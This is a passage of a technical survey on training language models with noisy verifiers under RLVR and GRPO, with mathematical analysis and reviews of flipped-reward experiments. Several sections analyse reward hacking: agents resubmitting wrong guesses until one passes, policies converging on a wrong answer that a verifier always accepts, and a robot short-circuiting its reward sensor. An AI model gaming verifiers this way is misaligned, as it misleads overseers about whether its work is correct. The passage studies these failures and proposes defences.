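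The table is a confusion matrix, which gives the error rates Wang and colleagues use to calculate their substitute rewards. For this verifier, those rewards are 0.03 for a reported 0, −0.26 for a reported 0.5 and 1.65 for a reported 1. A half-right answer then receives an average of 0.6 × (−0.26) + 0.4 × 1.65 ≈ 0.5, its true reward. The method requires every entry of the matrix, so three levels need six separate probabilities and ten levels need ninety. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each one as a level.

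Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, extended the matrix to continuous rewards without rounding them. Their generalized confusion matrix picks a new interval at random and shifts the reward by the distance between the old interval and the new one. If the intervals are 0.1 wide, for example, a reward of 0.23 that moves up two intervals becomes 0.43. They proved that such a matrix can approximate any change to a continuous reward within the same range to within the width of one interval. They pointed out that this kind of noise can change the optimal policy, unlike the positive affine changes that some earlier methods assumed. In both models, the chance of an error still depends only on the true reward.

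### Repeated attempts and longer episodes

RLVR normally gives one verdict per answer. Suppose instead that an agent can submit an answer, see the verdict and try again, that it earns a reward of 1 if any submission passes, and that each submission receives a fresh verdict. The chance that at least one of n wrong submissions passes is

1 − (1 − e₀)ⁿ

At e₀ = 0.1, at least one of twenty wrong submissions is accepted 88% of the time. A single correct submission is accepted only 70% of the time if e₁ = 0.3, so an agent gains more from twenty wrong submissions than from one correct one.

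Resubmitting right answers works even better, since at least one of three passes 97% of the time. An agent that can always find the right answer therefore still does best by submitting it. The incentive to guess is strongest for an agent that often fails. If its careful solutions are right 60% of the time, one careful submission earns 0.46 on average, about half what twenty guesses earn.

For a fixed number of attempts n, the chance of success when every attempt is right exceeds the chance when every attempt is wrong by (1 − e₀)ⁿ − e₁ⁿ. With these rates, the difference is 0.6 for one attempt, rises to 0.72 for two because the verifier accepts many right answers it rejected the first time, and falls to 0.12 for twenty. A strict limit on attempts can therefore make the verifier more informative, but allowing unlimited attempts makes it almost useless.

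A penalty for each submission also removes the incentive. A wrong attempt has a 10% chance of earning the reward and a right one has a 70% chance, so any penalty between 0.1 and 0.7 makes the expected net reward negative for wrong attempts and positive for right ones. The penalty must lie between e₀ and 1 − e₁, so a suitable one exists whenever J is positive. Storing the verdict for each answer prevents an agent from getting a new verdict on an exact repeat, but the agent may still get one by changing the wording.

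False positives also limit the accuracy of sampling answers until one passes, without any training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a 2024 finding that no amount of computing can raise this limit. Under the noise model, the limit is the share of accepted answers that are correct. For a policy with 5% accuracy and a verifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, it is 27%.

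A related problem arises when an agent receives a verdict at every step of a task. Over T steps, the average total reward is

e₀ · T + J · (number of right steps)

The first term is the same for every policy only if T is the same for every policy. With e₀ = 0.1 and J = 0.6, an agent that finishes in three right steps earns 2.1, while one that takes thirty wrong steps earns 3.0. The constant e₀ is harmless for single answers, but here it makes longer episodes earn more. The substitute reward of Wang and colleagues removes the constant. Using the same number of steps for every episode also solves the problem.

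### Errors that depend on the answer

The independence assumption matters most when the verifier's error rate depends on the answer's content. Let a(y) be the probability that the verifier accepts answer y to a given prompt. Without a KL penalty, a policy's reward is the average of a(y) over its answers, so the best policy gives only answers with the highest a(y).

A verifier might accept right answers 90% of the time and reject every wrong answer except one kind, which it always accepts. Suppose the starting policy gives right answers 50% of the time, that kind of wrong answer 0.5% of the time, and other wrong answers 49.5% of the time. The verifier accepts 1% of this policy's wrong answers, so the measured J is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. But a policy that always gives the accepted wrong answer gets an expected reward of 1, while one that is always right gets 0.9. The policy with the highest reward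 therefore has an accuracy of 0. As training moves toward it, the measured e₀ rises toward 1 and J falls toward −0.1.

Some right answer is optimal if and only if no wrong answer has a higher acceptance probability a(y) than the right answer most likely to be accepted. If the wrong answer most likely to be accepted ties with it, the best right and wrong policies are equally good. If every wrong answer has a lower acceptance probability, every optimal policy is always right. Averages such as J do not determine whether the condition holds, because it depends on the highest a(y) among right answers and among wrong answers.

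This condition is much weaker than independence. Acceptance rates can vary widely among right answers and among wrong ones, as long as the verifier accepts some right answer more often than any wrong one. Ranking all policies by accuracy does require independence. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers written as decimals 90% of the time, right answers written as fractions 50% of the time, and wrong answers 10% of the time. A policy that always gives the right fraction gets an average reward of 0.5. A policy that writes decimals and is right 80% of the time gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is higher although the policy is less accurate. The best possible policy under this verifier is still always right. If policies can mix answers freely, any difference in acceptance among right answers, or among wrong ones, lets some less accurate policy get a higher reward than a more accurate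 one.

False negatives alone cannot make a wrong answer optimal, unless the verifier rejects every right answer to a prompt, in which case all policies tie on that prompt. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, wrong answers earn 0 and any right answer with some chance of acceptance earns more. False negatives do change which right answers the policy prefers. A checker that accepts 1/3 and rejects 12/36 teaches the model to simplify its fractions, which may be harmless, while verifiers that reject right answers in English, like those of Egashira and colleagues, favour answers in other languages.

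These statements assume that the model can produce the right answer reliably. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it works in fractions and 60% of the time when it works in decimals, and the verifier accepts half of its right fractions and all of its right decimals. Working in fractions earns 0.45 and working in decimals earns 0.6, so false negatives alone push the model toward the less accurate method. The assumption also matters for false positives. A deterministic verifier, such as a fixed set of tests, always gives the same answer the same verdict, so a wrong answer can at best tie with a right answer that it accepts. But a model that solves the problem only 70% of the time earns about 0.7 by trying to solve it and 1 by writing a wrong answer that always passes.

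The optimum also does not determine how training gets there. Suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its acceptance rate, the form that Rad and colleagues derive for a step with a KL limit. In the example with the always-accepted wrong answer, right answers start out a hundred times more common than that wrong answer, and the verifier accepts both far more often than the average answer. Accuracy therefore climbs from 50% to a peak of about 98%. After that, the policy gives almost no other answers, and the wrong answer gains on the right ones because its acceptance rate is 100% and theirs is 90%. Accuracy drops back to 50% after about seven times as much training as it took to reach the peak, and then continues toward 0, so an engineer who stopped near the peak would see no sign of the problem.

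The expected gradient contains the same conflict. Cai and colleagues show in an appendix that, when errors depend on the answer, the update splits into a part that depends on average rates and a leftover covariance. For the uncorrected reward, the same split is

E[r · ∇_θ log π_θ] = J · ∇_θ p + (average over right and wrong answers of Cov(r, ∇_θ log π_θ | c))

Here e₀, e₁ and J are averages over the current policy's answers. The covariance is zero under the independence assumption. In a policy with one parameter for each of the three kinds of answer, the term with J lowers the parameter for the always-accepted wrong kind by 0.0022 at the start of training. But the wrong answers the verifier accepts are exactly those that this parameter makes more likely, so the covariance is 0.0050 and the parameter rises by 0.0027 overall. The policy therefore gives more of these wrong answers from the first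 step, even though J is 0.89.

Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether superficial features of an answer predict the verdict and also affect how likely the policy is to write that answer. If they do, the recommendation is to make the verifier harder to fool or model its reliability case by case, in addition to correcting for average error rates.

### Arbitrary corruption

If the errors can follow any pattern, no learning method can guarantee a good result. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward depending on the situation, or state. In one example, a cleaning robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and then observes the maximum reward.

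They measured performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with the best agent that knows the truth. Their "No Free Lunch" theorem is that when every true reward function and every pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent can have.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward in a state is R, the mirror world has a true reward of 1 − R and a corruption that turns it back into the same observed reward. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. At every step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other. The two verifiers in the previous section, which give identical verdicts but have opposite best policies, are a simple case of this pairing.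 The robot cannot tell from the observed rewards whether the shower reward or the reward for baking a cake is corrupt.

Wang and colleagues argue that their positive result does not contradict the theorem, because they assume a stochastic model of the noise. Random errors can still mislead an agent if they vary from state to state. Their method works because the same noise matrix applies in every state and the agent knows it or can estimate it.

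Everitt and colleagues also examined a milder case, in which the designers guarantee that some states are free of corruption and limit the number of corrupt states among the rest. Even then, in an environment chosen to be easy, agents that use Bayesian inference to estimate the true reward can suffer nearly the maximum regret. The paper offers two partial remedies. With richer data, the agent can learn a state's true reward from outside that state. Quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among high-reward options instead of seeking the highest, helps when options with high true reward greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

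In the example with the always-accepted wrong answer, drawing at random from the starting policy's accepted answers gives a right answer 99% of the time, while maximizing acceptance gives one 0% of the time. A KL penalty has a similar effect to random drawing because it also keeps the policy close to its starting point. The optimal policy is right 97% of the time with β = 0.2 and 40% of the time with β = 0.02. At 0.001, the value that Cai and colleagues used, its accuracy is almost zero. So a KL penalty can protect accuracy when a wrong answer always passes, even though it lowers accuracy when errors are random.

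## How much slower learning becomes

Noise that depends only on correctness does not change how policies rank, but it makes the best one slower to reach. The average update shrinks, so training takes more steps. Each verdict also carries less information about the answer, so training needs more sampled answers. As J falls, the number of extra samples grows faster than the number of extra steps.

### Steps

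For the plain policy gradient, the average update with a noisy verifier is J times the update with a perfect one. If the steps are small, the policy passes through the same sequence of parameter values as with a perfect verifier but needs 1/J times as many steps, which is 1.67 times as many at J = 0.6 and 5 times as many at J = 0.2.

Take the policy with one parameter z, the log-odds of a right answer. The average step changes z by η·J·p(1 − p), and a small change in z changes the accuracy p by p(1 − p) times as much. Accuracy therefore rises on each step by

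Δp = η · J · [p(1 − p)]²

Going from 20% to 80% accuracy takes 13.05/(η·J) steps. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, that is about 1,300 steps for a perfect verifier (J = 1), 2,200 at J = 0.6 and 6,500 at J = 0.2.

### Samples

Suppose an engineer wants to tell a policy with 40% accuracy from one with 60% by sampling n answers from each and comparing acceptance rates. The difference between the true acceptance rates is J · 0.2. The measured rates fluctuate, and the standard error of their difference is

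√( [q_A(1 − q_A) + q_B(1 − q_B)] / n )

For the difference to be three standard errors wide, the engineer needs 108 answers from each policy if the verifier is perfect. With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, the engineer needs 296, or 2.7 times as many. If the verifier flips 40% of all verdicts, so that J = 0.2, the engineer needs 2,808, or 26 times as many.

These multiples are close to 1/J², which is 2.8 at J = 0.6 and 25 at J = 0.2. The square appears because the standard error falls with the square root of n, so a difference half as large requires four times as many answers. The multiples would equal 1/J² exactly if the noise left the variance of the verdicts, q(1 − q), unchanged.

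At low accuracy, the variance depends heavily on whether the verifier's errors are false negatives or false positives. Consider policies with 2% and 4% accuracy and a verifier with J = 0.2. If all of its errors are false negatives, it accepts 0.4% and 0.8% of the answers. Acceptances are so rare that the rates fluctuate little, and the engineer needs only 5 times as many answers to tell the policies apart as with a perfect verifier. If all of its errors are false positives, it accepts 80.4% and 80.8%, and the engineer needs 135 times as many, because randomly accepted wrong answers far outnumber the right ones.

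### What a larger learning rate recovers

A designer who knows J can restore the average step to its full length by dividing the learning rate η by J, but this also enlarges the random part of each step. Rad and colleagues model the random part as a diffusion around the average path, with a size proportional to η/√G for groups of G answers. Over T steps, average progress is proportional to η·J·T, and the accumulated random deviation is proportional to η·√(T/G). The table applies these two formulas at J = 0.6. Each entry is a multiple of the value for a perfect verifier, and all four rows give the same average progress.

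| Change | Learning rate | Steps | Answers sampled | Random deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Raise the learning rate | 1.67 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Raise the learning rate and enlarge the groups | 1.67 | 1 | 2.78 | 1 |
| Lower the learning rate and train longer | 0.6 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 1 |

A larger learning rate makes up for the lost steps but doesn't recover the information lost to verifier noise. Matching the progress and steadiness of training with a perfect verifier takes 1/J² times as many answers, either in larger groups or over more steps. At J = 0.2, raising the learning rate fivefold makes the random deviation five times as large, and removing the extra deviation takes 25 times as many answers.

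Clipping sets a further limit, because a much larger learning rate gains little once the updates reach the clipping boundary.

The table assumes that the random part of an update depends on the variance of the verdicts, and that the noise leaves this variance unchanged. The first assumption is reasonable for a language model, where most of the difference between two answers' update directions is unrelated to correctness. It fails for the one-parameter policy, where all right answers push the parameter in the same direction and clean updates hardly vary. At 40% accuracy, with e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, that policy needs about 12 times as many answers for an equally reliable update, rather than 2.8 times.

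### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation s, which depends on the noise. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, a right answer's average advantage would exceed a wrong answer's by J·(1 − 1/G), so noise would multiply the gap by exactly J at every accuracy. Dividing by s replaces this factor with one that depends on the acceptance rate and group size.

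The derivation of the new factor assumes that the verifier's errors on different answers are independent, and it ignores the tiny constant ε. An answer's correctness affects its advantage only through its verdict. The verifier's acceptance rate is J higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers is J times the gap between accepted and rejected answers.

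Let a₁ be the average advantage of an accepted answer and a₀ that of a rejected one. The advantages in a group sum to zero, which gives

q · a₁ + (1 − q) · a₀ = 0

For the same reason, the average of r·A over a group equals the average of (r − r̄)·A. That is the average of (r − r̄)²/s, which is s²/s = s. Averaging over many groups gives q·a₁ = E[s]. It follows that a₁ = E[s]/q and a₀ = −E[s]/(1 − q), and the difference between them is E[s]/(q(1 − q)). The gap between right and wrong answers is therefore

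E[A | right] − E[A | wrong] = J · E[s] / (q(1 − q))

In a very large group, s is close to √(q(1 − q)), and the gap becomes J/√(q(1 − q)), which is Rad and colleagues' formula J/σ. In a small group, s = √(k(G − k))/G varies with the number k of accepted answers, and its average is lower than √(q(1 − q)). The finite-group formula and the figures that follow come from direct calculation under the noise model, not from a published source.

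### Eight answers at 12.8% accuracy

The table compares a perfect verifier with two that have J = 0.3, one making only false negatives and the other only false positives. All three cases use the policy's starting accuracy (12.8%) and the GRPO group size (eight answers) from the Python experiments of Rad and colleagues.

| Verifier | Acceptance rate | Groups with identical verdicts | Gap in groups of 8 | Gap in very large groups |
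|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12.8% | 33% | 2.26 | 2.99 |
| e₁ = 0.7, e₀ = 0 | 3.8% | 73% | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| e₀ = 0.7, e₁ = 0 | 73.8% | 9% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In very large groups, the verifier with only false negatives keeps 52% of the clean gap, far more than we would expect from its J of 0.3. It accepts so few answers that the standard deviation of the rewards is small, and dividing by it enlarges the advantages. Groups of eight lose most of this benefit and keep 33% of the clean gap, because 73% of them contain no accepted answer and produce no update.

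The verifier with only false positives rarely produces a uniform group, but most of the answers it accepts are wrong. These raise the standard deviation, and the gap falls to 27% of its noise-free value.

For an equally reliable update, the verifier with only false negatives needs about 3.6 times as many answers as a perfect one, and the verifier with only false positives needs about 19 times as many, although their gaps are similar (0.75 and 0.60). The two multiples come from dividing each squared gap by the share of groups with mixed verdicts and comparing the result with the clean case. The share of mixed groups measures the size of the random part of the update, because the average squared advantage is exactly 1 in a mixed group and 0 in a uniform one. That share is 27% with false negatives alone and 91% with false positives alone.

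Some training recipes discard uniform groups, and Gupta and Joshi give DAPO as an example. If the training program replaces each discarded group with one from another prompt of the same difficulty, then with false negatives alone, the average update per group used rises to 83% of the update with a perfect verifier. But the program must sample 3.7 groups for each one it uses, compared with 1.5 with a perfect verifier. The filter increases the average update per group used without reducing the number of answers the policy has to write.

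False negatives have an advantage over false positives only when the policy is weak. The two gaps are equal at 50% accuracy, and at 87.2% the advantage reverses, with gaps of 0.60 for false negatives and 0.75 for false positives. When most answers are right, a verifier that wrongly accepts the rest gives nearly uniform verdicts, while one that rejects 70% of right answers gives highly variable ones.

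### The path over a whole run

Rad and colleagues turn the large-group gap into a differential equation for the share of wrong answers, w = 1 − p:

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

where t counts training steps and σ = √(q(1 − q)). One factor of w(1 − w) comes from sampling. If nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, a group contains little contrast to learn from. The other factor comes from converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability.

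Every other factor is positive when w lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J alone decides whether w falls, rises or stays the same on average. At w = 0 and w = 1, w does not change. If w is exactly 1, the policy never writes a right answer, and Rad and colleagues point out that training cannot bootstrap learning on such a prompt. False positives make matters worse, because training then reinforces wrong answers at random. With e₀ = 0.1, 57% of groups of eight wrong answers contain at least one that the verifier accepts.

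Progress is fastest at intermediate accuracy. With a perfect verifier, the speed is η·[w(1 − w)]^1.5, which peaks when half the answers are right. Rad and colleagues show that symmetric noise leaves the peak at 50% accuracy and multiplies its height by J. Unequal error rates shift the peak. For J = 0.3, the paper's condition for the maximum puts it at 44% accuracy with only false negatives and at 56% with only false positives.

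The number of possible answers also affects the speed of learning. In the full equation of Rad and colleagues, w falls ten times more slowly for a prompt with ten equally likely right answers and ten equally likely wrong ones than for a prompt with one of each. This slowdown is the same for clean and noisy verifiers at the same point on the path, so it does not change how many times slower the noise makes learning.

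### The ratio of speeds

In their January 2026 preprint, Rad and colleagues write the ratio of the noisy speed to the perfect one as proportional to 1/J. Taken literally, this would make a worse verifier faster. Their example, in which training at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps, shows that 1/J describes a ratio of times. The ratio of speeds that follows from the differential equation is

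(noisy speed)/(perfect speed) = J · √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

With symmetric noise of 25%, J is 0.5. At 50% accuracy, the noisy and clean rewards have the same standard deviation, so training takes exactly twice as long. At 12.8% accuracy, the noise raises the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.46, and training takes 2.8 times as long.

In the version published at ICML 2026, Rad and colleagues replace the ratio with a rescaled time τ that advances by η·|J|/σ per training step. As a function of τ, the share of wrong answers follows the same curve for every verifier with positive J. The noise affects only how many training steps one unit of τ takes.

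This holds for each prompt separately, because the analysis treats prompts as independent. Learning speed differs between prompts because σ depends on the accuracy on each prompt. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so under GRPO the noise changes how much weight each prompt has, even if J is the same for every prompt.

### The last few percent

Late in training, the type of error matters more than J. The result depends on what happens to σ as the last wrong answers disappear. Rad and colleagues derive two laws for large t:

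- if e₁ > 0, then w ≈ √(e₁(1 − e₁)) / (η·J·t)
- if e₁ = 0, then w ≈ 4 / (η²·J·t²)

In the first case, doubling the training time halves the share of wrong answers. In the second, which includes a perfect verifier, it cuts the share to a quarter. With a learning rate of 0.01, reaching a 1% share of wrong answers takes about 2,000 steps with a perfect verifier, 3,700 with e₀ = 0.7 and e₁ = 0, and 15,000 with e₁ = 0.7 and e₀ = 0. Reaching 0.1% takes about 6,300, 11,500 and 153,000 steps, respectively.

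The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation σ. When nearly every answer is right and there are no false negatives (e₁ = 0), the verifier accepts nearly every answer, so σ is tiny. The rare rejected answer, which is always wrong, then receives a very large negative advantage. False negatives keep σ high however good the policy becomes, so no rejection receives a large penalty, and most of the rejected answers are right.

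Real groups are too small for this amplification to continue. If one answer out of eight is rejected, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of that size. For a policy that is almost always right, the finite-group formula gives a gap that tends to J·√(G − 1) when e₁ = 0. A constant gap makes dw/dt proportional to w², so w falls as 1/t for every verifier. The 1/t² law can therefore hold only while a typical group still contains several wrong answers.

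The table shows the number of training steps needed at a given accuracy when J = 0.3, divided by the number needed with a perfect verifier and the same group size.

| Accuracy | Only false negatives, large groups | Only false positives, large groups | Only false negatives, groups of 8 | Only false positives, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 1.9 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
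| 99% | 15 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

In groups of eight, the slowdown stays between 2.8 and 4.4, not far from 1/J = 3.3. The 1/J rule works better for small groups than for the large ones that the theory assumes, because small groups limit how much the division can enlarge an advantage.

In Rad and colleagues' experiments, false positives did more damage than false negatives at J = 0.3. They cite this as support for the late-time laws, but those laws predict the opposite order. The laws also describe a policy that is almost always right, whereas these runs ended near 15% accuracy. The gaps of 0.75 and 0.60 calculated for 12.8% accuracy match the order they found.

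The powers of t also depend on how an update changes the probabilities. Rad and colleagues derive a variant in which a KL term limits each step, and its equation has one fewer factor of w(1 − w). If e₁ > 0, the share of wrong answers then shrinks exponentially, at the rate η·J/σ. Their project page says that wrong answers also shrink exponentially under ordinary GRPO, but the equation there has a power-law tail. Because that equation leaves out the effect of noise on σ, it gives a slowdown of exactly 1/J at every accuracy. A language model's parameters affect many prompts at once, so its training may not follow either variant closely. The late-time laws are more useful for showing which kind of error slows the final stage than for predicting the number of steps.

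### A fixed training budget

If training could continue indefinitely without a KL penalty, a slower policy would eventually reach the same accuracy as a faster one. Real runs end after a set number of steps, so slower learning lowers the final accuracy. The table shows results from the one-parameter equation at the start of this section, with average updates and no division by the standard deviation, for a policy that starts at 12.8% accuracy. With a perfect verifier, the policy reaches 50% at the end of the short budget and 99% at the end of the long one, which is 11 times as long.

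| J | Accuracy after the short budget | Accuracy after the long budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 90% |

After the short budget, the loss is larger than one would expect from J. At J = 0.3, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, which is 14% of the gain with a perfect verifier. Learning accelerates until accuracy reaches 50%, so a policy that learns slowly also doesn't reach the period of fastest progress. After the long budget, accuracy with the same verifier is only 4 points lower than with a perfect one, because the policy trained with the perfect verifier has reached the stage where each further step adds little. Two experiments with the same noise can therefore show very different losses if one stops while accuracy is still low and the other when it is close to its maximum.

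A learning rate that decays to zero over the run limits the total distance the policy can travel, just as a fixed number of steps does. Adding steps at the end, when the rate is almost zero, brings little improvement. With a KL penalty, even unlimited training leaves a gap, because the penalty lowers the accuracy of the optimum.

A gap at the end of a run therefore does not show that noise has changed the best policy, and runs of fixed length cannot show that the gap would close. Rad and colleagues stopped their runs after 1,410 steps, when accuracy was still rising wherever J was positive, and they take no position on where it would have ended up.

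## Training with randomly flipped rewards

If an experimenter randomly flips a reliable checker's verdicts at the rates e₀ and e₁, the noise model holds exactly. The theory predicts the effect on accuracy at each J, but it averages out the randomness of sampling and treats each prompt separately. Training runs with flipped verdicts show how well the theory describes a real language model.

### Python problems at five values of J

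Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They took 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems from OpenR1, a public project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. They used GRPO in groups of eight answers, with clipping but no KL penalty, and flipped each verdict independently. Each run lasted two passes through the training problems, or 1,410 steps, and they ran every setting with five random seeds.

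The table gives the average share of validation problems the model solved on the first attempt. Before training it solved 12.8%. The last column is a calculation, not a published result. It applies the finite-group formula for GRPO to a policy that starts at 12.8% on every problem, with the learning rate set so that training with the perfect verifier ends at the measured 20.8%.

| J | e₀ | e₁ | Measured accuracy | Calculated accuracy |
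|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | 12.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 17.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | (fitted) |

When J is zero or positive, the measured accuracies follow the calculated order, and noise lowers accuracy slightly less than calculated. Closer agreement would be surprising because the calculation treats all problems as equally hard. At J = 0, the gain of 0.6 points is about four problems out of 594, which fits the prediction of no systematic change.

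At J = −0.1, the theory correctly predicts that accuracy falls but greatly underestimates how far. The verifier accepts 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. With a difference this small, the model should have lost less than half a point of accuracy, but it lost almost all of it. In the equation for very large groups, accuracy would take about 29 times as many steps to fall to 0.16%, even with a verifier that reversed every verdict.

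Rad and colleagues suggest that truncation explains part of the discrepancy. As a model gets worse, it may write longer answers that exceed the length limit. Their training software gives these answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. Shared parameters may also contribute. Under this verifier, nonsense gets a higher average reward than a correct program, and a single change to the model can turn its answers to every problem into nonsense. Neither explanation has been tested, but the result suggests that a slightly reversed verifier can do damage much faster than its J implies.

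These runs support the prediction that the direction of learning depends on the sign of J. They include only one negative value of J, so they place the change of direction between −0.1 and 0.3. The nearly flat result at 0 agrees with the predicted boundary.

These runs cannot show whether noisy training reaches the same endpoint as clean training. When training stopped, even the model with a perfect verifier solved only 20.8% of the problems, and the J = 0.3 models were 4.8 and 6.2 points behind it. Longer runs could settle the question. By the same calculation, the model should reach 20.8% after about 2,200 steps at J = 0.7. At J = 0.3, it should need about 4,100 steps if all the errors are false negatives and 5,100 if all are false positives. A noisy run that levelled off below 20.8% would count against the theory.

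### Which kind of error did more harm

At J = 0.3, the model trained with only false negatives reached 15.98%, and the one trained with only false positives reached 14.64%. Rad and colleagues conclude that false negatives are easier to tolerate. They cite their late-time laws in support, but those laws favour the false-positive run, which did worse.

The early stage of training explains the order better, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes false negatives less harmful while the policy is weak. The calculation above gives 14.9% against 14.4%, which is the right order but a smaller gap than the measured 1.3 points. Chance may account for the rest, because 1.3 points is eight problems out of 594, and the standard error of a single run's score is about 1.5 points at 15% accuracy. Averaging five runs reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

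This small difference has had some influence on later advice. Rad and colleagues warn practitioners that false positives are especially dangerous. Gupta and Joshi cite the same runs to argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J, and use this to defend rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Under the noise model, false negatives do more harm once the policy is right more than half the time. No run in this set came near that accuracy, so the evidence for the advice comes only from weak policies. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger are a separate danger, which random flips do not reproduce.

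### Mathematics problems with flipped questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty. They sampled four answers to each problem and, with a chosen probability, reversed the verdicts on all four. Both error rates equal that probability, so reversing the verdicts on 40% of problems gives J = 0.2. The noise model still applies because it allows errors on several answers to occur together.

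The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% flips. At 50% flips, where J = 0, Lv and colleagues report that training collapsed, which Gupta and Joshi interpret as the failure to learn that the theory predicts.

A question whose verdicts are always reversed has a J of −1, so a model trained on it many times could learn to answer it wrongly. That probably did not happen here, because accuracy levelled off within 150 steps, and with 128 questions in a batch the model would have seen only a third of the training set by then.

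The small loss at 40% flips is harder to explain, because learning should take about five times as many steps when J = 0.2. Lv and colleagues propose that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. The speed of learning may need such an explanation, but the direction does not, since the verifier still accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Lv and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports the idea that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Instead of checking answers, they gave a small reward for each of about 40 phrases, such as "We know that", that appeared in the output. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept reasoning until it ran out of space before giving an answer.

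So most of the improvement from 5% required hardly any information about correctness. The starting score also understates the model's ability, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6% on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning in a different evaluation set-up. The gain that depends on correctness is closer to the 5.6-point gap between the phrase reward and the clean reward. The run with 40% flips gained 1.8 of those points, about a third. This estimate is rough because it uses peak scores, which overstate the performance of unstable runs by taking the highest point of a fluctuating curve.

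Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected independent flips to slow convergence but barely affect the final result, though they did not test this. The Python experiments used independent flips, and in a run of 1,410 steps, slower convergence was enough to lower the final result by several points.

### Models that tolerate less noise than predicted

Llama-3.1-8B tolerated less noise than Qwen. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with 30% of rewards flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning ability, and Llama also did much worse than Qwen with clean rewards. Low starting accuracy cannot fully explain the result, because Qwen2.5-7B started at 5% and withstood more noise.

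Rad and colleagues' equations allow such a collapse when sampling is random. Noise shrinks the average update but not its random part, so a series of bad updates could bring the model to a point where it never writes a right answer, and training cannot recover from there. This experiment used no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. It is unknown whether Llama collapsed this way, and J alone does not predict the collapse.

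Gupta and Joshi collect other signs that random errors harm some models more than others. Egashira and colleagues found that random errors usually delayed learning, but the OLMo model ended with lower performance when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. El Mansouri and colleagues combined independent flips with a KL penalty, and performance fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Vision-language models also differ widely in how many corrupted labels they can withstand.

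Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with reward models, which are neural networks that score answers to open-ended questions. On a validation set with equal numbers of better and worse responses, the three reward models were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, or J = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. After 200 training steps, GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the 85% scorer had a net win rate only 4 points above the one trained with the 75% scorer, but 25 points above the one trained with the 65% scorer. The least accurate scorer's scores were also bunched around the middle, with about a third of the variance of the most accurate scorer's, so the experiment could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of score variance.

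### Gains from rewards with no information

The strongest apparent counterexample comes from rewards that ignore the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, so e₀ = e₁ = 0.5 and J = 0, as in the second row of the table above. After 300 steps of GRPO, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

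The result did not depend on the coin being fair. If a verifier accepts every answer with probability γ, then e₀ = γ and e₁ = 1 − γ, so J is zero for any γ. Shao and colleagues obtained gains of 15 to 20 points with γ at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, though after different numbers of steps. With γ = 0, every answer received the same reward, so the model was not updated and did not improve.

With random rewards, the expected update from the rewards themselves is zero, consistent with the theory. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, most of the penalized answers are right too, and because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, the two effects cancel on average. The gain therefore has to come from some other part of the training process.

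The effect depended strongly on the model. Llama3 and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under rewards without correct information. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which have less math-specific training than Qwen2.5-Math, improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The lack of clear improvement under the random reward agrees with the failed run at 50% flips on Qwen2.5-7B. In the Python experiments at J = 0, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points.

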